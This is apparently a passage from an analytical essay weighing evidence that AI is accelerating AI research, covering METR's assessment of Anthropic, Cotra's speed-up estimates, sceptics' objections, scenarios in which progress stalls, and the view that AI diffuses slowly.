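Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which grades its research work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works autonomously. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that 26% of the work had reached AL4 by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while people oversee it. None had reached AL5. If Claude did that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would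 go only about 1.35 times as fast. A larger speed-up would have to come mainly from the work that people still lead with Claude's help.

| Quantity | Figure for Anthropic | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by AI | Over 80%, May 2026 | Anthropic's own count |
| Share of AI research that Claude leads | 26%, August 2026 | Anthropic's own index |
| Researcher productivity | About 12 times, October 2026 | Informal staff polls |
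| Rate of progress on benchmarks | 1.9 times the earlier rate | METR's analysis of Anthropic's scores |
| Part of the increase caused by AI | About 80% | METR's guess |

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the pace of progress and its cause is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount and internal surveys; thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in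 2027* lists the data at length.

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this kind of scale, exponential growth in ability appears as a straight line. From October 2025, the line for Anthropic's models is 1.9 times as steep as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), a rate of about two years of its earlier progress per year. thezvi quotes METR's overall judgement that Anthropic is improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

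In an intelligence explosion, the doubling time would keep getting shorter, rather than shortening once and then staying constant. One year of scores is hardly enough to distinguish the two.

The estimate also depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under METR's alternative choices, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would mean some of the acceleration isn't real, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would make the comparison unfair to Anthropic. Excluding the newest internal models gives an estimate of about 1.7. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October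 2026.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Much of its case that AI is the cause rests on ruling out other explanations. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a burst of hiring, a new store of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted. METR thinks such factors probably did play a large part in late 2025. It guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration, but it applies this figure only to the current pace and calls it very uncertain.

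Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mostly as an assistant. It cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although the researchers described "signs of life". METR also looked for bottlenecks that might block further progress in the next 12 months, including limits on algorithms, data, and compute for training or experiments. It found no convincing sign of one, but its view changed several times as it received more information, and it says it is not confident in the result.

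Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. METR states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Publishing everything might not have settled the argument, since METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

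The redactions matter more because Anthropic's public account was not a good guide. In August the company told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

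Anthropic sets that threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. The estimate is so close to two that the choice of baseline matters. METR's baseline is the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, which may be lower than Anthropic's.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers far more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

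Cotra treats a model's overall capability as the product of its training compute and what Anthropic has called compute multipliers, the compute savings from better algorithms and architectures. Training compute has kept growing at its old pace, so the multipliers must explain all of the acceleration. If they supplied half of the earlier progress, they must now grow three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, and if they supplied two-thirds, two and a half times as fast. She widens the range to two to three times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

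Next she assumes that researchers and experiments matter equally in finding new multipliers, and that compute for experiments has also stayed on its old trend. Research effort is then the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute, which is the σ = 1 case in the models described earlier. To double or triple research effort through labour alone, the company needs four to nine times as much labour.

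The last step takes into account that ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so researchers must keep speeding up just to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months they would need to be sped up perhaps ten times. She compares this to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less.

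Her tenfold figure is sensitive to small changes in the inputs. Suppose software efficiency tripled every year until six months ago and has improved at a faster, constant pace since. The table shows the speed-up in labour this requires at two values of β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Labour and experiments are given equal weights.

| Pace of software progress, relative to before | Speed-up needed at the start | After six months, β = 0.7 | After six months, β = 1 |
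|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 2 times | 4 | 8.6 | 12 |
| 2.5 times | 6.3 | 20 | 32 |
| 3 times | 9 | 42 | 81 |

The second row, at the bottom of Cotra's range, corresponds to researchers working about ten times as fast. The bottom of the range is reasonable, because if AI causes only 80% of a doubling in overall progress, it roughly doubles the pace of software progress, and other factors supply the rest. But the top of her range would require researchers to work 40 or 80 times as fast, which nobody at Anthropic appears to claim. If software progress has tripled, at least one of her other assumptions must be wrong.

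The assumption about experiments is probably the weakest. Doubling the pace of software progress would initially require researchers to work 2.7 times as fast if labour had a weight of 0.7 instead of a half, and eight times as fast if it had a weight of one-third. METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but that does not show how much compute Anthropic gave to experiments. If it ran twice as many experiments as the old trend would predict, the researchers would need only half the speed-up.

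### What staff say about their own speed

Cotra notes that her result is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees who used its best unreleased model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double the gain that staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

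The agreement between the two numbers only weakly supports either one. Cotra's method could have given 4 or 30 with equally defensible inputs, and METR considers the polls very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that employees put little effort into their answers, and that speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

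People also tend to report larger gains in speed than in the value of their work. In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, the median self-reported speed-up was three times, while the reported gains in value were 1.4 to 2 times. If Anthropic's staff were reporting speed and the same ratio applied, their 12 times speed-up would correspond to a gain in value of about 6 to 8 times. The workers METR surveyed estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. This is a steady rise, much slower than the doubling within months that Anthropic's staff describe, though few of those surveyed would have had access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

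Staff surveys can also mislead in the other direction. In February, Anthropic used one to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was low, but mostly because of other evidence.

### The case against a doubling

Public benchmark scores show much less acceleration than Anthropic's internal ones. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. That is a little faster than the trend since September 2024, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year, but far from twice as fast.

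Both sets of scores could be accurate. Naam points out that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier for a while by adopting methods others have proved. METR says that Anthropic's early rate may have been unusually low. Anthropic's best models were also absent from the public index because it had not released them. thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

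The choice of models can affect any test of this kind. When Epoch AI tests for acceleration, it prepares the data in several ways, such as counting only models that set a record on release, or only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A doubling that appeared under all of these choices would be much more convincing than one that depended on three unreleased models from a single company.

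Anthropic found no sustained doubling when it published the system card (a document of test results and risk assessments) for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. According to thezvi, Anthropic's estimate was at least 1.5 times. The later card for Claude Haiku 5.5 reported 1.7, and METR then estimated 1.9 with still newer models. These figures may reflect a real acceleration, but their uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, and each new model changes the fitted line.

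Naam reports that the economists Garicano and Imas attribute much of the faster progress to faster growth in spending and other inputs. This explanation is partly compatible with METR's, because spending includes staff, data and experiments as well as training. But it would mean that AI causes a smaller share of the faster progress, and METR's reasons for putting that share so high are redacted.

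Robin Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias, does not take the acceleration at face value. He lists several other readings of the numbers:

- The jump may have happened only once. METR's data fit this about as well as they fit the beginning of a runaway.
- The benchmarks may be saturating, meaning that models are close to the maximum score. This would more naturally hide progress than exaggerate it, although it also leaves the index dependent on fewer tests.
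- Developers may have optimised their models for the measured tasks at the expense of everything else. AECI is vulnerable to this, since it concentrates on tasks whose answers a computer can easily check.
- Companies may have moved training compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Scores on checkable tasks would then rise quickly without any faster growth in total compute, until the shift was complete.

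The move to reinforcement learning is probably the most serious of these. METR had figures for training compute in each area and could have tested the explanation, but no one else can test it from the public version of METR's assessment.

Hanson also argues that if AI had greatly improved programmers' productivity, total pay for programmers should have risen noticeably, and it has not. A commenter on his post replied that coding agents had been good enough to matter for only about a year, and that companies had not yet completed an annual round of pay and hiring decisions with them. The reply seems right about timing. Total pay is also a poor test of what happens inside an AI company, where staff use better models than programmers elsewhere.

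### Short tasks and whole projects

Naam bases his doubts on the work that AI systems do inside OpenAI and Google. In September, OpenAI published monthly data on how often its agents completed real research tasks of different lengths. In November, it published a longer series with revised methods. Google released a similar chart for one period with Gemini 4 Argon. On Naam's reading, AI at OpenAI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes, while at Google the figure is about nine minutes. His figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because he allows for impossible requests and broken tools.

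Extrapolations from benchmark scores give task lengths of roughly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's figure, and six hours, 41 times Google's. Part of the gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who already knows the codebase may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

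These results are strong evidence against treating a benchmark score as a measure of independent research ability. They are weaker evidence against a current doubling at Anthropic, because an assistant that fails one in five short tasks can still save its user a lot of time if its mistakes are easy to spot. The slow growth is harder to explain away. Researchers may have given the agents harder tasks as the models improved, which would hold the success rate down, but checking this would require a measure of difficulty besides length. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic because the company has not published a comparable series.

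In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully. An agent that needs this much help can still take on a task of several days, but only under supervision.

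The results are more discouraging when AI runs a whole project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two projects are a very small sample, and Anthropic's internal models in October were newer than either system. Still, the failures fit what METR heard at Anthropic, which is that people direct the research and AI makes them faster.

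If the agents mainly lack judgement, a model with better judgement could take over whole projects without any further progress in coding. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes a 30 November essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which said that AI could not yet build its own successor but "may be capable of it in the near future". In response to METR's assessment, McCandlish had promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. To settle the matter for outsiders, that analysis would need to include the rate at which Claude completes real research projects and how much compute and human help each one took.

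## AI progress that stalls

Anthropic's models probably improved faster in 2026 than before, but a technology can speed up shortly before it levels off. The effects of a stall depend on the level of ability AI has reached. If AI stalls below human ability, people continue to supervise it. If it stalls at human ability, companies can still copy good AI workers for the price of the computers that run them, so the economy could grow very fast, as in Hanson's world of emulated minds. If it stalls above human ability but before an intelligence explosion, Vinge's singularity may already have arrived.

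Real AI systems have uneven abilities. If progress had stopped in early December 2026, they would have remained better than every mathematician at some problems but worse than ordinary researchers at running a project alone.

### The Age of Failed Dreams

In Vinge's "Age of Failed Dreams" scenario, AI progress stalls below human ability. In his 2007 talk, Vinge supposed that nobody ever learns to write the software for real machine intelligence. As early signs of this, he pointed to enormous software projects at the FBI, the US tax authority and air traffic control that never ran.

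The failure then spreads to hardware. Customers buy faster chips to run software that uses them, so if ambitious software keeps failing, they stop buying them and manufacturers slow development of better ones. Moore's law fails even if no physical barrier is in sight. Materials research also stagnates, partly because it relies on new generations of computers, and this makes better chips even harder to produce. Vinge saw some comfort in such an age, since people might catch up on important insights they miss when technology changes too fast.

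| Vinge's symptom | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Writing software remains a job for software engineers | No longer true at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code |
| Projects that try to exploit more powerful hardware fail spectacularly | Mostly the opposite: developers have turned more computing power into better models |
| Backers walk away from failed projects | They are leaving some data-centre projects, but not because the software fails |
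| Demand for better hardware falls | Demand exceeds supply |
| Simple, regular structures such as data storage stagnate last | Memory chips, which are highly regular, are among the scarcest parts |
| Machines that assemble products atom by atom never arrive | Nobody has built a general-purpose one |

The fourth symptom matters most because the rest of the decline follows from it. The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix to maintain strong earnings* (2026) quotes Sean Hwang of the credit-rating agency Moody's as saying that the big cloud companies would have invested more in 2026 if the two Korean chipmakers could have supplied enough memory. Data-centre projects do fail, but for other reasons. 정 (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*, cites a count of at least 47 large American projects that developers delayed or withdrew, or that failed to win approval, and attributes these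 setbacks to power shortages, slow permits and the burden of funding.

The software failure in Vinge's scenario, which he never thought the most likely future, had not happened by late 2026. But the later steps in the scenario do not depend on why demand falls. Chipmakers would also slow down if their customers still had uses for more chips but ran out of money to buy them.

### A ceiling at the human level

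In his 2000 essay, Broderick suggested why AI might reach human level and go no further. Natural selection has produced no higher mind in the last 100,000 years, so perhaps something structural stops minds at about our level.

A hundred thousand years is only about 4,000 human generations, and natural selection favors traits that lead to more surviving offspring, whether or not they increase intelligence. A bigger brain also needs more energy, which our ancestors had to get from food. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what a resting body uses. Brain size is also limited because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, whereas transistors can switch billions of times.

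None of the three limits applies to machines. Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer* cites a Goldman Sachs figure of 31 gigawatts for the electricity demand of American data centres in 2025, enough to power about 1.5 billion human brains. Machines use energy far less efficiently than brains do, so the comparison doesn't measure their intelligence, but it does show that we can infer little about what engineers can build from the fact that evolution didn't produce a larger brain.

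Games provide a more direct test of whether AI progress stalls at the human level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and chess programs kept improving until no human had a realistic chance against them. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players, in 2016. The next year its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing itself, beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none after three days of training. Nothing in the rules of either game marks the human level, and the programs did not stop improving when they reached it.

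A weaker version of Broderick's argument still holds. AlphaGo Zero could surpass human play because the rules of Go determine who wins. Language models start by imitating human writing, and they have surpassed people most where a computer can check their answers. Overcoming Bias notes that many observers attribute AI's fast gains in mathematics and coding to easy checking, and that AI's skill at essays plausibly comes from the huge stock of human prose. In work such as choosing a research direction, where a computer can't check the answers and few examples are better than the best human work, AI could level off near the human level for a long time. It would stall because it lacked feedback to learn from, so a better way of judging such work could let progress resume.

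### Power, memory and data

AI progress could also stall because developers cannot get enough of the inputs they need, such as electricity. Goldman Sachs expects American data centres to need 66 gigawatts in 2027, more than double the 2025 figure, but Dagens PS reports that the bank expects only about 60% of the capacity planned for next year to open on schedule, and about half for the year after. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* reports that connecting to the grid can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European hubs. Several American projects therefore plan to generate their own power.

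Local opposition also delays data centers. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) estimates that $64 billion of planned investment was halted in the third quarter of 2026. JPMorgan expects the industry to add 151 gigawatts from 2027 to 2031 at a cost of $7 trillion, or about $46 billion a gigawatt. At that price, the investment halted that quarter would have paid for about 1.4 gigawatts, while the industry is expected to add about 30 gigawatts a year. If the $64 billion leaves out the chips, which make up much of the cost, the loss in gigawatts is larger, but still far too small to stop the build-out. Opposition at this scale mostly postpones construction or moves it elsewhere.

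Memory may be the tighter limit over the next two years. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory beside it to supply the model's numbers quickly enough. According to Moody's, as reported by Key4biz, customers have already booked almost all the AI memory that manufacturers can make in 2027 and 2028. A company that wants to grow faster than its bookings allow has to outbid another company. The limited supply of memory caps how fast the whole industry's computing power can grow, but doesn't stop the growth.

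Training data is a different sort of limit because human writing can't be manufactured. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Developers have since relied more on model-generated text and on practice problems with checkable answers. Both work well in mathematics and code but help less where nobody can tell a good answer from a plausible one. A data shortage would therefore probably slow progress in some skills but not others.

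### How a fall in investment would slow AI

All these inputs cost money, and the largest buyers have begun to run short of their own. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. All but Microsoft invested so much that they had negative cash flow that quarter, according to *AI capex boom* (Business Standard, 2026). Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to sell $85 billion of new shares, and Meta is considering $95 billion. The European Central Bank also counts over $4 trillion of AI commitments that do not yet appear as debt on the technology companies' books, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

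Investors then became alarmed. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, describes a week in November when the Nasdaq fell 10%, its steepest weekly drop since 2020, even though the chipmaker Nvidia had just reported that its revenue had more than doubled. Fakti.bg's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains* explains how a fall in share prices could lead to repeated cuts in investment. Companies would find it harder to raise money and would postpone data centres. Chipmakers and energy companies would then lose orders, and their lower revenues would reduce investment again. Vinge's sequence could follow, with chipmakers cutting back their plans for better hardware.

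The first step had begun for the weakest borrowers. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports a yield of almost 18% on bonds of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing power. Few businesses can build anything profitably when they borrow at that rate. The largest companies can still borrow, though the cost of insuring Oracle's and Alphabet's debt against default reached a record high.

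Whether the circle continues depends on revenue from customers. Hanson claims on Overcoming Bias that this revenue has levelled off far below what could justify the spending. Cloud sales look healthier, having risen 103% in a year at Google and 39% at Amazon, according to Business Standard. But AI companies are big cloud customers, and some pay with money that their suppliers invested in them. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such circular financing makes the underlying demand hard to gauge, so the cloud figures do not fully refute Hanson's claim.

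A cut in investment would take time to affect AI models. The Korea Times reports that Moody's sees little risk of a cut in 2027 because companies have already committed a substantial part of the money. *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文, 2026) collects forecasts that spending growth will slow or reverse in 2028. JPMorgan expects AI-related investment to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027, then barely grow from early 2028. For 2028, Morgan Stanley expects 12% growth in cloud companies' spending, while the consultancy Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall by about 10%. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* gives a higher forecast for 2027, which the research firm TrendForce made before the sell-off and which also covers Chinese companies.

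Total computing power would not shrink as soon as spending fell, because each year's purchases add to the chips already in use. If the industry had bought 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of computing power in four successive years and retired none, it would have 15 units. The table shows how fast that total would then grow.

| Purchases after year 4 | Growth in year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep doubling | 107% | 103% | 102% |
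| Stay at 8 units | 53% | 35% | 26% |
| Drop to 4 units and stay there | 27% | 21% | 17% |

Better chips for the same money would raise these figures, and retiring old chips would lower them. The total keeps growing in every row, but much more slowly once purchases stop rising.

AI progress would slow less than growth in the stock of chips, because software improves too. According to the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, software efficiency triples each year, which adds about 7 points a year to the Epoch Capabilities Index. If training runs grow in step with the total stock of chips, the doubling in the first row adds another 4.5 points a year. If chip purchases stay flat, that contribution falls to 1.5 points by year 7, and overall progress slows by about a quarter. Progress would slow more if the shortage of chips also limited experiments. If this halved the pace of software progress,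 the annual gain would fall from nearly 12 points to about 5.

The telecom boom of the late 1990s is a partly reassuring precedent. Croucher writes that many of the companies that built the networks went bankrupt, but demand eventually caught up and the networks were used. AI hardware would keep less of its value, because optical fibre lasts for decades while a leading chip is outdated within a few years. The next owner could still use the buildings and power connections. An investment crash on its own therefore looks more likely to delay AI progress by several years than to end it.

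### S-curves

The physicist Theodore Modis expects a stall for a more general reason. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argued that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever, and that apparent exponential growth is the early part of an S-curve. The usual equation for an S-curve is *dx/dt* = *kx*(1 − *x*/*L*), where *L* is the ceiling. While *x* is far below *L*, the term 1 − *x*/*L* is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. Absolute growth is fastest when *x* reaches half the ceiling, and then it slows.

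AI progress must follow an S-curve, but early data can't show where the ceiling is. Suppose two logistic curves start at 1 with a growth rate of *k* = 0.7 a year, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000. After three years they stand at 7.6 and 8.1, a gap that measurement error could easily hide. After twelve years they stand at 98 and 817. Someone who knows only that AI must follow an S-curve therefore can't tell whether progress will start to slow next year or long after AI has passed human ability.

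Kurzweil replies that when one technology approaches its ceiling, a new one often takes over. Computing passed from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. Each had its own S-curve, but computing power overall kept growing roughly exponentially. A similar shift has happened in AI on a smaller scale. As it became more expensive to improve models by training them on more text, developers turned to reinforcement learning and to letting models reason for longer before answering.

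Overall progress stays exponential only if each new method arrives before the last one levels off and raises the ceiling by about the same factor. If a method arrives late, progress stalls temporarily. Modis argues that the successive curves form a larger S-curve, which must also level off. That seems unavoidable in a finite world, but we can't tell from this when it will happen, and runaway growth could still come first.

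### The sceptics and the exhausted benchmarks

Some researchers name a specific method and explain why they think it will stop producing progress. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in September 2026. He thinks text contains too little information about how the physical world works. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have been trained on in text. He favours systems that learn from video to predict what will happen and use the predictions to plan. AI's success in mathematics does not refute him, since mathematics can be done without a body. Hanson also sees only limited gains so far from attempts to train AI for physical tasks in simulations. But if LeCun is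 right, progress will resume once someone gets his alternative to work.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow because of rising costs. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum of his series on AI and compute, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He has argued that reinforcement learning brought large gains cheaply because it started as a tiny part of the cost of training. Suppose it accounts for 1 unit of cost in a training run that costs 100. Using a hundred times as much reinforcement learning only about doubles the total, to 199. Another hundredfold increase raises the total to 10,099, about 51 times the previous figure. Companies can make the first increase in a year but may never be able to afford the second. Cheaper methods could still prove Ord wrong, but continued progress through December 2026 would not, because he expects the slowdown from 2027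 onward.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long objected that neural networks make unpredictable mistakes on problems unlike those in their training. In September 2026, Expansión reported that he disputed claims that GPT-6 Astra was a general AI. Unreliability matters more as tasks get longer. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot notice its errors, completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds 90% of the time. Marcus's objection could therefore weaken quickly, since a modest improvement at each step makes much longer tasks possible. It would remain strong if the errors cluster in unfamiliar situations, where extra training on familiar ones does not help.

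The sceptics' opponents can point to tests that were supposed to last for years:

- FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and that Epoch AI had declared the test saturated.
- ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles that people find fairly easy. Leading models scored in the low single digits when it appeared in March 2025, and Google reported about 85% for a Gemini model eleven months later.
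- ARC-AGI-3 requires a system to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, gave the best model 0.5% at its release in March 2026. In September it gave Astra 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory.

By the like-for-like figure, AI systems still had room to improve on ARC-AGI-3 after six months. But these results are strong evidence against the views that AI would stall at its 2025 level or that language models could never handle new puzzles.

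These test scores are much weaker evidence against a stall above human ability. A test can't measure ability beyond its maximum score, so scores flatten near 100% whether or not ability is still growing. Test designers also prefer questions with answers that a computer can check, which are the kind AI learns fastest, so AI could get perfect scores on every test while progress on everything else stalls for a long time. Scores from 2026 also are not evidence of whether there will be enough memory chips in 2028, or investors willing to pay for them.

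## Powerful AI and slow change

In this scenario, AI keeps getting more capable, perhaps far surpassing people at most intellectual work, but takes decades to change the economy and daily life. It differs from a stall because the technology never levels off. It could overlap with an intelligence explosion, since AI could repeatedly improve itself inside a few companies while hospitals, courts and building sites changed at their usual pace.

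Broderick's catalogue of possible futures, published in 2000, includes one in which things change slowly. He rejected it because the technologies behind the Spike, above all computing, were already improving exponentially. This is a reason to doubt that technology will progress slowly, but it is a weak objection to slow change as its defenders now describe it. They accept rapid progress in AI and deny only that society will keep up.

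### Four stages with different speeds

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for this future in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean trivial. They distinguish four stages that people often lump together as "AI progress". Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is a person or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which firms, habits and laws change so that people can use it well. Narayanan's slides of the same title illustrate the stages in order with one example: language models, code editors with AI built in, individuals who make simple apps with those editors, and software tailored to each user.

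| Stage | What limits its speed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Ideas, data and computing power | New kinds of language model |
| Product | Reliability in the real world | Self-driving cars needed over two decades of trial and improvement; AlphaZero mastered chess in hours |
| Adoption | Habits and the time it takes to learn | Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, under 1% of users chose them on a given day |
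| Reorganisation | Staffing, law and agreement among many parties | Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century |

The gap between a method and a product is widest where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made.

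Impressive demonstrations can hide the same gap. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92 in fees. Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors pointed out that the prompt had grown to many thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the agents' logs. They still counted the result as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

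The argument for slow change allows for fast invention. Most limits on the stages after invention lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. In a guide to the essay on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a disappointing new model is not evidence for their view and a breakthrough is not evidence against it. This makes the view hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor declined to offer a scenario when people who expect an intelligence explosion asked them what the world would look like in 2035 or 2045. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

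Their claim about outside limits is stronger for some limits than others. A drug trial has to wait to see whether patients recover. But many people ignored ChatGPT's thinking models only because they had to select them, and when OpenAI made GPT-5 choose automatically, use of thinking models rose dramatically. Better AI could also help companies reorganise, by writing the software that connects old systems or by training staff. A new company built around AI has nothing to reorganise, though it still has to win customers from existing companies.

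Learning to trust AI's work may be the slowest part of adopting it. A commenter on Overcoming Bias imagines using AI to make a shared piece of software three times faster, but doubts that colleagues would approve the change, because somebody would first have to understand and check it. On this view, companies benefit from AI only as fast as people can review its work, unless they stop reviewing it.

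*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. This objection seems right, because a slow first decade would fit both Narayanan and Kapoor's view and a future in which the pace changes once AI can do the reorganising itself.

### The forty years after Edison's power station

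Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David, whose study Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, the benefits of electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics.

Early buyers of electric motors mostly used them to replace steam engines and left the rest of the factory unchanged. One large motor turned the same overhead shafts and belts, and the machines stood wherever the shafts ran. This saved little. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor, which let owners arrange machines in the order of production and redesign the building around them. Workers in these factories had more autonomy, so owners also had to hire and train differently. Every industry had to find out by experiment what worked.

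A company that gives all its staff a chatbot has done roughly what those early buyers did. But a factory building lasts for decades, and few owners would pull down a working one for a modest saving. Much office work has no such building to replace, so the last stage could go faster this time, even if it is still the slowest.

Noah Smith doubts that the gains must be gradual where they occur. On Noahpinion, he argues that technologies can bring brief bursts of productivity, which he calls local Singularities. As evidence he cites a 2024 study of electrification by Fiszbein and colleagues and a 2005 study of computer-controlled machines by Bartel. He says it is easy to write down a model in which output rises smoothly as AI ability does, but that other technologies have not usually worked that way.

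AI can change each trade abruptly while the economy as a whole changes slowly. Suppose an economy has 40 trades of equal size, and AI doubles output in each of them within two years of becoming worth adopting there, which is growth of 41% a year. If one trade starts each year, the whole process takes 41 years and adds about 1.7% a year to total output, a mild acceleration. If one trade starts each month, the process takes a little over five years and adds 14% a year.

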